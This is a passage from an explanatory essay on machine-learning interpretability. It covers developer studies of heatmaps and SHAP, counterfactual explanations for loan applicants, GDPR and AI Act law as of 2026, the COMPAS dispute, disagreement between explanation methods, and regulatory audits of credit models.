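| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Even without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model. But a rating of 3 is neutral and probably wouldn't stop a company from using the model. People leaned towards rejecting it only when they had both the warning and the concept scores.

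A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, so a developer who checks untagged X-rays may see nothing strange. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps also raise false alarms, often highlighting a tag even when the model wasn't using it. A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason for suspicion, and a developer needs a test such as DeGrave's swaps to confirm that the model uses it.

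*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues' measurements don't rule this out. On untagged images, three of their four heatmap methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for the sound and faulty models, by the researchers' rule of thumb. But a developer usually has no sound version of the model for comparison. The choice of method also matters. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compared heatmap methods on a model with a known shortcut and found one variant the most promising for exposing it.

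### Data scientists and their tools

Developers may also misread the tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model. The other five used a black-box model of similar accuracy, along with SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

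The exercise contained six common problems. For example, the researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which is one way developers fill in missing values. As a result, the model predicted unusually high incomes for 38-year-olds. Four of the 11 participants questioned this. Another said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

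On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Since nobody worked without a tool, the study can't show whether the tools led participants to find more problems or fewer.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to express suspicions, and their ratings of its readiness for use did not detectably differ. Only 18.3% of all participants rated its readiness as low. Depending on the chart, between 1.9% and 5.6% could accurately describe what its scores meant, and about half didn't understand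 them at all.

Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and found them less demanding. Caruana, who helped develop the additive models, co-wrote this paper, but the researchers had registered the comparison in advance. Participants who had used machine learning for longer, or who read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, so training might help, though the survey didn't test this. The researchers discarded 56 responses that contained gibberish or repeated the same text, but some of the remaining participants may also have answered carelessly.

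### What companies use interpretability for

Data scientists sometimes work with others to find a model's faults. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including banks, healthcare firms and software companies. The practitioners described working with people the researchers call model breakers, such as doctors, business analysts and legal auditors, who know the subject well enough to notice when a model behaves strangely. A healthcare data scientist said that discussions with model breakers sometimes revealed inputs that were incorrectly coded or had far too much influence.

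This is probably a better way to find faults than giving a data scientist charts, because recognising a fault takes knowledge of the subject. The asthma rule looked wrong only to people who knew something about asthma. The data scientists in Kaur's study had nobody to ask.

Many of the practitioners had tried SHAP or LIME, two popular attribution methods, but they were generally uneasy about both. One said that LIME gave very different results from one run to the next. The practitioners also built test cases for which they knew how the model should behave, and looked for unusual cases in which it might fail. Once a model was in use, the fault was sometimes in the software that supplied its data, and an explanation of the model alone might not reveal it.

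Practitioners also used interpretability to help people make decisions, to learn from data and to win trust. Many said that persuading colleagues to trust a model often came before their other reasons for explaining it. One data scientist in finance said that gaining the trust of legal and compliance staff had eased some restrictions on which models the team could use and how closely it had to monitor them. Easing restrictions could be reasonable if the explanations show that a model is sound. But Kaur and colleagues found that people may be willing to use a model even when its explanations are nonsense, so explanations could also weaken the checks that would catch a fault. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because Hong and colleagues recruited participants through acquaintances and referrals.

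### Finding the same faults without explanations

Developers can look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each look for one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness or contrast. If a classifier can use that difference to tell X-rays labelled positive from those labelled negative, the dataset contains a shortcut. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. A newer tool, described in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, screens large collections of X-rays and suggests which ones a person should review.

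Each approach can miss faults that another would find:

| Approach | Fault it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an additive model | Asthma appearing to lower risk | Faults hidden among thousands of terms |
| Testing on other hospitals' data | COVID-19 models failing on Spanish X-rays | Patterns that exist in those hospitals too |
| Editing the input | Dependence on side markers | Features that nobody thinks to edit |
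| Checking the training data | Differences in sharpness or contrast | Differences that nobody thinks to check |
| Heatmaps | Dependence on a visible marker | Faults that aren't visible in the images examined |

Developers can test a model on outside data without guessing the fault in advance. This is probably the best first check for X-ray models, and explanations can then help to identify the cause of a failure. An additive model isn't practical for X-rays, because the same pixel shows different parts of the body in different images. But for hospital records, reading the model can reveal a fault like the asthma error, which more data of the same kind would only reinforce.

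Most experiments on developers and explanation tools date from 2020 to 2022 and used image classifiers or simple tables. Their results for particular heatmap methods may not apply to newer ones, or to language models, which researchers audit with different tools. People probably still struggle to recognise unexpected faults, because that difficulty depends on what they know as well as on the tool. In the 2026 bicycle-rental experiment described earlier, people still had trouble finding a model's weak points.

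## Explanations for people whom a model judges

Loan officers and developers use explanations to evaluate a model. A refused loan applicant is in a weaker position, because the model has already judged them and they usually can't inspect or change it.

An explanation could still help in three ways. The imaginary lender from earlier starts everyone at 60 points, subtracts 15 for each late payment, adds 5 for each year the oldest account has been open, and lends to anyone who scores at least 70. The applicant with two late payments and a six-year-old account scores 60. If the lender says that late payments pulled the score down, the applicant knows this and can stop wondering whether the reason was their name or address. If the bank recorded one of those payments as late by mistake, the applicant can contest the decision, and the corrected score of 75 would get them the loan. If the record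 is right, they may want recourse, meaning steps they can take to get a different decision later.

An explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, but it may provide one of these benefits without the others. A loan applicant who is told "Your accounts are too new" learns a reason for the rejection and may decide to wait, but won't discover that their record contains a false late payment. Contesting a decision also requires someone with the power to reverse it, and recourse depends on how the lender will treat a future application.

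*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that even a reliable and unbiased algorithm can undermine people's autonomy if it hides how they could affect its results. Disclosure may also benefit applicants who never use it. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), having to reveal how a system decides gives an organisation a reason to understand and check it first.

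### The argument for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that institutions owe people explanations as a matter of right. The argument uses T. M. Scanlon's account of rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and costs nobody so much that they could reasonably reject it. The premises follow this pattern:

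1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within powerful institutions that they can't avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy means having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. Josef K., the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this. The first premise covers only hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically opt out of, such as courts, welfare offices and lenders. Officials in a hierarchy can apply rules for bad reasons, and they know little about the lives of the people below them. Most people accept part of this premise, since they think punishment is legitimate only if the offender had a chance to obey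 the law.

To support the second premise, Vredenburgh describes IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. The city used it in deciding whom to fire, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Human bureaucracies can be just as opaque, so the proposed right applies to them too.

One objection to the third premise is that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, not an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though nobody had explained the rejections to them. Vredenburgh replies that most people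 in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father and wouldn't have seen what the score meant. Likewise, someone who loses a job offer over a credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor one. To object, they need to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant.

The case supports the premise less well than it first appears to. Behm had legal expertise that others lacked, and an explanation alone might not have made up for that lack. Vredenburgh in effect accepts this by adding free experts and advocates to the right, modeled on the caseworkers who help people claim welfare. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which form or signature was missing.

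The cost premise is the hardest to defend. A simple explanation may be too vague to use, while a detailed, personal one may cost too much to produce. Vredenburgh answers that people usually need only the general rule and the reasons for it. For instance, an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments spread each person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they were out of work and properly claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could challenge false debts without learning more about their own cases.

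That rule was simple enough to state exactly. With a neural network, the general rule has to come from a simpler model that imitates the network, and the imitation may be wrong. If it matches the network for 95 applicants out of 100, the other five could get false reasons. The network's decisions may be hardest to imitate for people with unusual circumstances, who may also be the most likely to have grounds for an appeal. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation has to be true to be useful, and would forbid opaque high-stakes systems that impose harms or hand out entitlements while leaving people no way to learn how to meet the rules. Where an institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, rougher explanations may be enough.

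Karlan and Kugelberg, however, argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases, or for most kinds of explanation. Even on Vredenburgh's account, an explanation of why the state denied someone benefits is useless if they cannot appeal. And if only a few routes lead to a good job or a loan, creating more of them may help people more than advice on how to compete for the existing ones.

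### Are people asking more of models than of humans?

A human loan officer may not know why one applicant seemed more reliable than another. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this argument after reducing it to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, the complaint that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

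Zerilli and colleagues cite research showing that people are often unaware of their own prejudices and invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents for something to justify it. We accept the judge's stated reasons without asking how the judge's brain reached the decision. By contrast, a British House of Lords committee said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues worry that such rules would keep the most capable models out of the fields that could gain most from them.

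Some researchers who don't oppose a right to explanation think models should give the sort of reasons people give one another, which mention a few important factors and leave out the details of the computation. A car insurer, for example, could tell a customer how much their age, driving experience and night-time trips affected their predicted risk of an accident.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that an explanation sometimes needs to describe how a system works. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor misled software that controlled the angle of the Boeing 737 Max. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down would give the kind of reason a person gives, but would leave out the design mistake of relying on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh hold software to a higher standard of explanation than people by default,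 because software is far easier to inspect and change than a brain. They allow that other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque model, could outweigh this default.

Their second argument is that some models' decisions have no explanation that people could understand. A network might base its decision on a sum of hundreds of weighted pixel values that matches no concept people have a word for. Software can produce a readable approximation, but nobody can be sure that it captures what the network computed.

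The crash shows that somebody must be able to examine a system's design, but in that case it was an accident investigator. A passenger or a refused borrower would have little use for the details of the design. The second argument is more directly relevant to people whom a model judges, because a list of plausible factors doesn't help them if the model used something else. The double-standard objection is also weaker against Vredenburgh, whose proposed right to an explanation applies to decisions by human officials too.

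Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, place the problem earlier, in how the decision is made. They argue that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration", some about evidence and some about practical reasoning. A decision-maker might fail in the duties about evidence by ignoring available facts or using facts it shouldn't. Suppose the applicant had sent the lender a letter from the bank admitting its mistake over the late payment. A lender whose model cannot take letters into account has wronged the applicant even if it explains the refusal perfectly. A lender that doesn't know what its model relies on can also hardly tell whether it has considered anyone properly, so on this view interpretability matters to the applicant partly because the lender needs it to check its own decisions.

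### How to compute a counterfactual

A lender can produce a counterfactual without opening the model at all. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), wanted it to help people understand a decision, contest it and change the result in future. To find the nearest point at which the applicant would have got the loan, the lender looks for the imaginary data x′ that minimise:

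λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the imaginary data, and y′ is the score the applicant wanted, in this case 70. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving away from the real data. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the search raises λ until the model's score is close enough to y′.

Years and late payments have different units, so the lender needs a common scale for distance. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between an applicant and the median applicant:

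d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

Suppose the MAD is 1 for late payments and 4 years for account age. Removing one late payment is then a distance of 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and making the account two years older is a distance of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Per point gained, account age costs 0.05 and late payments 0.067, so the search changes only account age. As λ rises, the best answer moves towards the target:

| λ | Account age in the best answer | Score |
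|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6 years (no change) | 60 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 years | 67.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.95 years | 69.75 |
| 1 | 7.995 years | 69.975 |

The distance term always leaves the answer slightly short of the target, so the lender has to round up. It can then tell the applicant, "If your oldest account had been open for eight years instead of six, you would have got the loan." Adding up absolute differences tends to produce short advice like this because it favours changing one or two inputs over changing all of them slightly. This explanation would appeal to a company that regards its code and weights as trade secrets, because it reveals neither.

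The sentence gives only part of the reason, though. It doesn't mention late payments, so the applicant still has no cause to check the record for the bank's mistake. It also doesn't explain why an older account should count in anyone's favour, which the applicant would need to know to argue that the rule is unfair.

### When the advice fails

Several answers can be equally near. If account ages varied less, with a MAD of 2 years, either an account two years older or one fewer late payment would be at a distance of exactly 1, and either would get the applicant the loan. The formula would select the older account only because it gives exactly the target score of 70, while one fewer late payment gives 75, a difference that doesn't matter to the applicant. The lender could report both answers, but a model with fifty inputs may have hundreds of nearby ones, and a list that long would be little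 easier to use than the model.

Some of the answers describe things nobody can do, such as undoing a late payment. Programmers can restrict the search to inputs that people can change, but these differ from person to person. One applicant could work longer hours to earn more, while another can't because they have a child to look after. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that inputs to a model don't neatly match actions in the world. For example, someone advised to raise their income may change jobs, which resets their length of employment and could lower their score.

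The formula treats each input as if it could change while everything else stayed the same. Karimi and colleagues show how this can make advice needlessly demanding. In their example, a lender adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, for a total of $200,000. According to a counterfactual, they would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people save 30% of any extra salary. If the applicant's salary rises to $85,000, their balance rises to $28,000, and the total is:

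85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000

Because salary also affects savings, a raise of $10,000 is enough, rather than the $25,000 in the counterfactual. To work this out, the lender needs to know how salary affects savings, which it can't learn from the model's inputs and outputs. In other cases, the lender may be wrong about cause and effect and give advice that doesn't work.

Causes also matter to the lender because borrowers who ask for higher credit limits, as in the earlier example, improve their scores but not their ability to repay. Vredenburgh therefore thinks people should learn the rule itself and what tends to make borrowers repay, rather than which inputs would change the model's decision. Such advice would be better for both borrowers and lenders, but producing it takes social science, and it offers less certainty about any one application.

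Finally, the model may change before the applicant returns. Suppose they wait two years, reach the 70 points they were told they needed and find that the lender has raised the threshold to 75. The counterfactual was true of the old model but has become bad advice. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to make some loans under a rule it had replaced, perhaps because too many borrowers defaulted.

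### The law in December 2026

The EU's main provisions on such explanations are in the GDPR. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 22 prohibits decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) includes an explanation of the decision among these safeguards, but the GDPR mentions that explanation only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but is not binding.

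In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought the omission was probably deliberate. They noted that companies did not have to say which records had most influenced a decision, although knowing this would greatly help someone looking for errors.

The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in February 2025, in the Austrian phone-contract case (C-203/22). It treated the right to information as a right to an explanation, because people need an explanation to use their right to contest a decision. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A counterfactual, which the court thought might be enough, would not always help people contest a decision, as the example of the false late payment shows.

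An earlier ruling, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. An agency therefore cannot escape Article 22 just because the lender sends the rejection letter.

The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text from June, is part of the negotiations over a proposal to amend the GDPR and several other digital laws.

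*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Whoever uses the system must explain what role it played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It goes beyond Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers cases in which a human makes the final choice with a model's help.

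The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, changed the Act's timetable and made it less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems do not apply to uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since August. However, a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until the definition applies, in which case the right would have little practical effect for another year.

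In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Datta's *Did artificial intelligence deny you credit?* explains that this can teach people how to repair damaged credit. Lenders must give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on the Act's implementing regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" could therefore be an adequate reason, although it doesn't tell applicants how much longer they would have to stay in their job.

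The American duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. As Britain moves away from restrictions like Article 22, Oxford Law Blogs (2026) recommends that it take the same approach and create a right to reasons for any adverse credit decision. This would avoid the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues complain about and spare applicants having to prove that a machine decided their case, which they are poorly placed to do.

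### Do people benefit from these explanations?

Most of the experiments described so far can't show how explanations affect the people a model judges, because the participants were judging other people's cases, such as the loan applications in Cau and Spano's experiment. An applicant has different questions, such as whether the lender has the facts right and what to do next.

In *The explanation dialogues*, legal experts answered a questionnaire about explanations that current methods produce for a credit decision, and then gave interviews. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They also objected that the lender, who writes the explanation, has different interests from the person who receives it. If people who work with the GDPR professionally have trouble with these explanations, most borrowers probably will too, though the study didn't test borrowers.

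Binns and colleagues showed members of the public imagined automated decisions, such as a refused loan, with different kinds of explanation, and asked how just the decisions seemed. The kind of explanation mattered mainly when people saw several and could compare them. A real applicant gets only one explanation, so its style may have little effect on whether they feel fairly treated. But the participants had lost nothing, and feeling fairly treated is a poor guide to whether someone could spot an error in their record.

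The Australian welfare debt case is more encouraging, because people used an explanation to correct mistakes that had cost them money. The rule was simple, its flaw was easy to understand, and campaigners publicised the flaw. The case is some evidence that explaining general rules and providing advocates helps, but hardly any that sending each person a computed counterfactual does.

These findings are weak support for laws that cover millions of decisions. None of them shows how often refused applicants correct an error or later get a loan because of an explanation. A lender or regulator could find out by randomly assigning applicants to receive the usual list of reasons, a counterfactual, or either one with access to an adviser. Researchers would then have to follow the applicants for several years and record whether those who got loans repaid them, because an explanation might teach people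 to raise their scores without improving their finances.

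## Explanations as evidence of fairness for regulators and the public

An applicant who is refused a loan sees only that decision, so they can't tell whether the lender turns down one group more often than another. A regulator, journalist or researcher can compare many decisions and may be able to study the model too. The hope is that one of these outsiders will read the model or an explanation of it, notice discrimination and force a change.

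Outsiders can also look for discrimination without understanding the model. Suppose a court uses a score to predict which defendants will be arrested again. An outsider can take the defendants who were not arrested again and calculate what share of each racial group had been labelled high-risk. If this false positive rate is 30% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants, the outsider has found a disparity using only the scores, the later arrests and each person's race. Interpretability is worth requiring for this purpose only if it adds something to such a test. It might show what causes the gap, which people need to know to decide whether it is unfair and how to fix it. It might also reveal a problem without waiting for the outcomes, which can take years.

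### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts and parole boards use to judge how likely someone is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, collects 137 pieces of information through a questionnaire and keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed records from Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, who had a higher false positive rate than white defendants. ProPublica also fitted a regression and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal history. Northpointe rejected the charge, using a different definition of fairness.

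*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that secrecy misdirected this debate. ProPublica's regression assumed that each extra year of age changed the score by the same amount, and Northpointe's documentation described the formula that way. To check, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age. They expected the lowest score at each age to belong to someone with no other risk factors, whose score would depend only on age. If the documentation was right, these lowest scores would form a straight line. Instead, they fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

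The researchers then subtracted this effect of age from the score and tried to predict the remainder. Their best model had a typical error of 0.506 with a defendant's race as an input and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But they had none of the questionnaire answers about work, education or drug use, which also affect the score, and they admit that only Northpointe could confirm their reconstruction. The analysis is therefore better evidence against ProPublica's regression than in favour of COMPAS.

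It also leaves the difference in false positive rates unexplained. To show how such a gap can arise, Rudin and colleagues tested a simple rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, who were younger (with a median age of 27, against 33 for white defendants). COMPAS had a larger gap, about the same as that of another simple rule based on age and the number of past offences. People can see what causes the age rule's gap and argue about whether a court should hold youth against a defendant, without first having to argue about the cause, as they do with COMPAS.

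Secrecy also hid possible mistakes. One man with 28 earlier charges, 11 of them for robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest score for violence. According to the documentation, only age could lower a score, so somebody may have entered his record wrongly or left it out. No outsider could check. A prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He couldn't get the decision changed, because without the formula he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score.

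Rudin and colleagues conclude that courts should put transparency ahead of other kinds of fairness. They argue that a public formula is easier to debate and that being able to check the calculation is part of a fair procedure. They also argue that simple public rules predict new arrests as well as complicated scores do, so courts gain nothing from secrecy. But researchers had already published such rules, and courts, which were not obliged to adopt them, went on using the complicated scores.

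### Different methods, different explanations

A company that won't publish its model, or has one that nobody can read, might offer post-hoc explanations instead. An outsider then has to know whether to believe them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods to the same predictions and measured how far the results agreed. The simplest of their measures compares the *k* most important inputs according to each method:

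feature agreement = number of inputs on both lists ÷ *k*

For example, one method might give late payments, income and account age as the three main reasons for refusing a loan, while another gives late payments, income and postcode. Two of the three match, so the agreement is 0.67. Stricter measures also require the matching reasons to be in the same order or to push the prediction in the same direction.

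One of the models was a neural network trained on the Broward County data to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk. It used seven inputs, including race. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods usually agreed even less about a model that sorted news articles, where each word was an input. But two of the methods, LIME and a version of SHAP, agreed closely about which parts of a photograph mattered.

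Explanation methods often disagree in practice. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had frequently run into this. In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies compared conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were about a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third were about which explanation matched their intuition. One participant noticed that a method gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. A regulator who received a different method's explanation might not have seen that sign.

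Fourteen participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb to resolve the disagreement, five didn't know how to resolve it, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. People would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both miss discrimination.

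### Explanations from a company with something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is usually no single correct explanation of a complex model's decision. LIME looks at how the output changes close to one case, while SHAP compares the case with a reference population. Both are reasonable ways to measure an input's contribution, and nothing in the model makes one of them the correct one. Counterfactuals have the same problem. In a standard dataset of German loan applicants, which has 20 inputs per applicant, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

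The choice of explanation method matters less when the people giving and receiving the explanation want the same thing. A developer looking for a fault can try several methods and investigate anything odd. But a bank that has refused a loan may have to defend its decision against the applicant who receives the explanation. The bank can choose the method and settings that make the decision hardest to challenge, and nobody can prove that choice wrong.

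A regulator could check whether the explanations at least match the model's behaviour. This would require submitting cases to the model and seeing the results, and Bordt and colleagues point out that the regulator could then test the model for discrimination directly, using its own data. They conclude that the explanations would be redundant. Their argument is convincing for known concerns such as race or sex. An explanation might still suggest a problem that nobody had thought to test for, as heatmaps did with the markers on chest X-rays, but a company with something to hide has little reason to provide such an explanation.

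Bordt and colleagues' argument has limits. There is a definite answer to whether one applicant's result changes when their recorded sex changes, even if there is no single correct ranking of the model's reasons. The argument is also limited to post-hoc explanations. They expect interpretable models to be harder to misrepresent, though they knew of no study that had tested this.

An experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, shows how much the choice of explanation can affect an outsider's judgment. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or commit a crime if released on bail. Then they asked 41 law students whether they would trust it enough to put it into use. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, all of which matched at least 97% of its predictions:

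| What students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation that mentioned race and gender | 10% |
| Explanation that left them out | 70% |
| Explanation that left them out and mentioned past jail terms and missed court dates | 88% |

An explanation can thus hide a model's use of a protected trait and still agree with nearly all of its predictions. Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are very large. Of six other students who could question the model by asking for different explanations, only one trusted it. That is encouraging, but six students are too few to show that questioning works.

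The experiment measured whether the model seemed acceptable to students, and those who approved of it would have put a discriminatory system into use. It did not test whether people who see explanations make fairer decisions about defendants, and a change in how fair a model seems is poor evidence of whether they do.

### Readable models or targeted audits

A regulator could avoid the problem by allowing only models simple enough to read. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) uses economic theory to work out when this is a good idea. In the paper's setup, a lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay. The regulator also values accuracy but wants a smaller gap between the average scores of minority applicants and others. It can't take in a complex model, so it sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables.

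The regulator has two options. It can make the lender use a simple model containing only a few variables, which it can control completely. Or it can allow a complex model and dictate the weights in the summary, leaving the lender free to choose everything the summary doesn't capture. Blattner and colleagues assume that both sides know the same facts about borrowers, that the lender obeys the rules, and that both measure prediction errors by their squares. They prove that the regulator should allow the complex model if and only if:

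error in summarising (L − R) < error in summarising R

Here L is the lender's ideal score for each applicant, R is the regulator's, and each error is the smallest a linear summary can achieve. With a simple model, the regulator loses everything about R that a few variables can't express. With an audited complex model, it loses only the part of its disagreement with the lender that the audit doesn't detect. Simple models are therefore better when the two disagree strongly about something hard to detect, and worse when the disagreement is small or easy to summarise.

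The regulator also has to choose what to put in the summary. Many explanation methods try to describe a model's overall behaviour, but Blattner and colleagues prove that a targeted audit works better. Such an audit uses the variables that best capture the disagreement. If the concern is racial disparity, these are the variables that best predict whether someone belongs to a minority, even if other variables matter more to the score.

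The researchers tested this on the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models used 518 variables and the simple ones five. They assumed that the lender would approve anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%:

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
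| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |

The targeted audit almost eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced accuracy less than the simple model did. But minority applicants' scores were still 4 points lower on average, which would matter if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates. The researchers calculated how an obedient lender would respond, but a real one might look for ways around the audit. A linear regression on five variables is also a weak basis for comparison, because an additive model with dozens of curves, like the one for pneumonia, might have predicted better while remaining readable.

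Bordt and colleagues' objection is weaker here because the regulator chooses the summary. Such an audit is closer to a test of outcomes than to an explanation, and applicants wouldn't learn from it why the lender refused them.

### How simple models can create inequity

Simplicity may even work against fairness. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) imagine a college or employer that ranks applicants by a score. They assume that an applicant's true quality depends on their features, not their group, but that features associated with high quality are rarer in a disadvantaged group. They call a model simple if it sorts applicants into categories by some features, ignores others, and gives everyone in a category its average score, as a short decision tree does.

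They prove that every such model has a more complex alternative that is never worse, and sometimes better, in both the average quality of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group. They also prove that if a simple model ignores group membership, adding that information makes the model more accurate but reduces the disadvantaged group's share of those admitted.

One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. To put invented numbers on it, suppose 200 applicants are identical apart from their essays. A strong essay means a quality of 90 and a weak one means 50. Of the 100 advantaged applicants, 60 have strong essays, compared with 30 of the 100 disadvantaged ones. The college has 30 places and chooses at random between applicants with equal scores:

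| Rule | Average quality | Disadvantaged share |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 68 | 50% |
| Ignore essays but prefer the advantaged group | 74 | 0% |
| Read essays | 90 | 33% |
| Read essays and put strong disadvantaged applicants first | 90 | 100% |

A college that cares only about quality gains a reason to discriminate when it stops reading essays, because group membership then becomes a clue to what the essays would have shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr. When local laws stopped employers from asking applicants about criminal records, the racial gap in callbacks grew, possibly because employers used race to guess who had a record.

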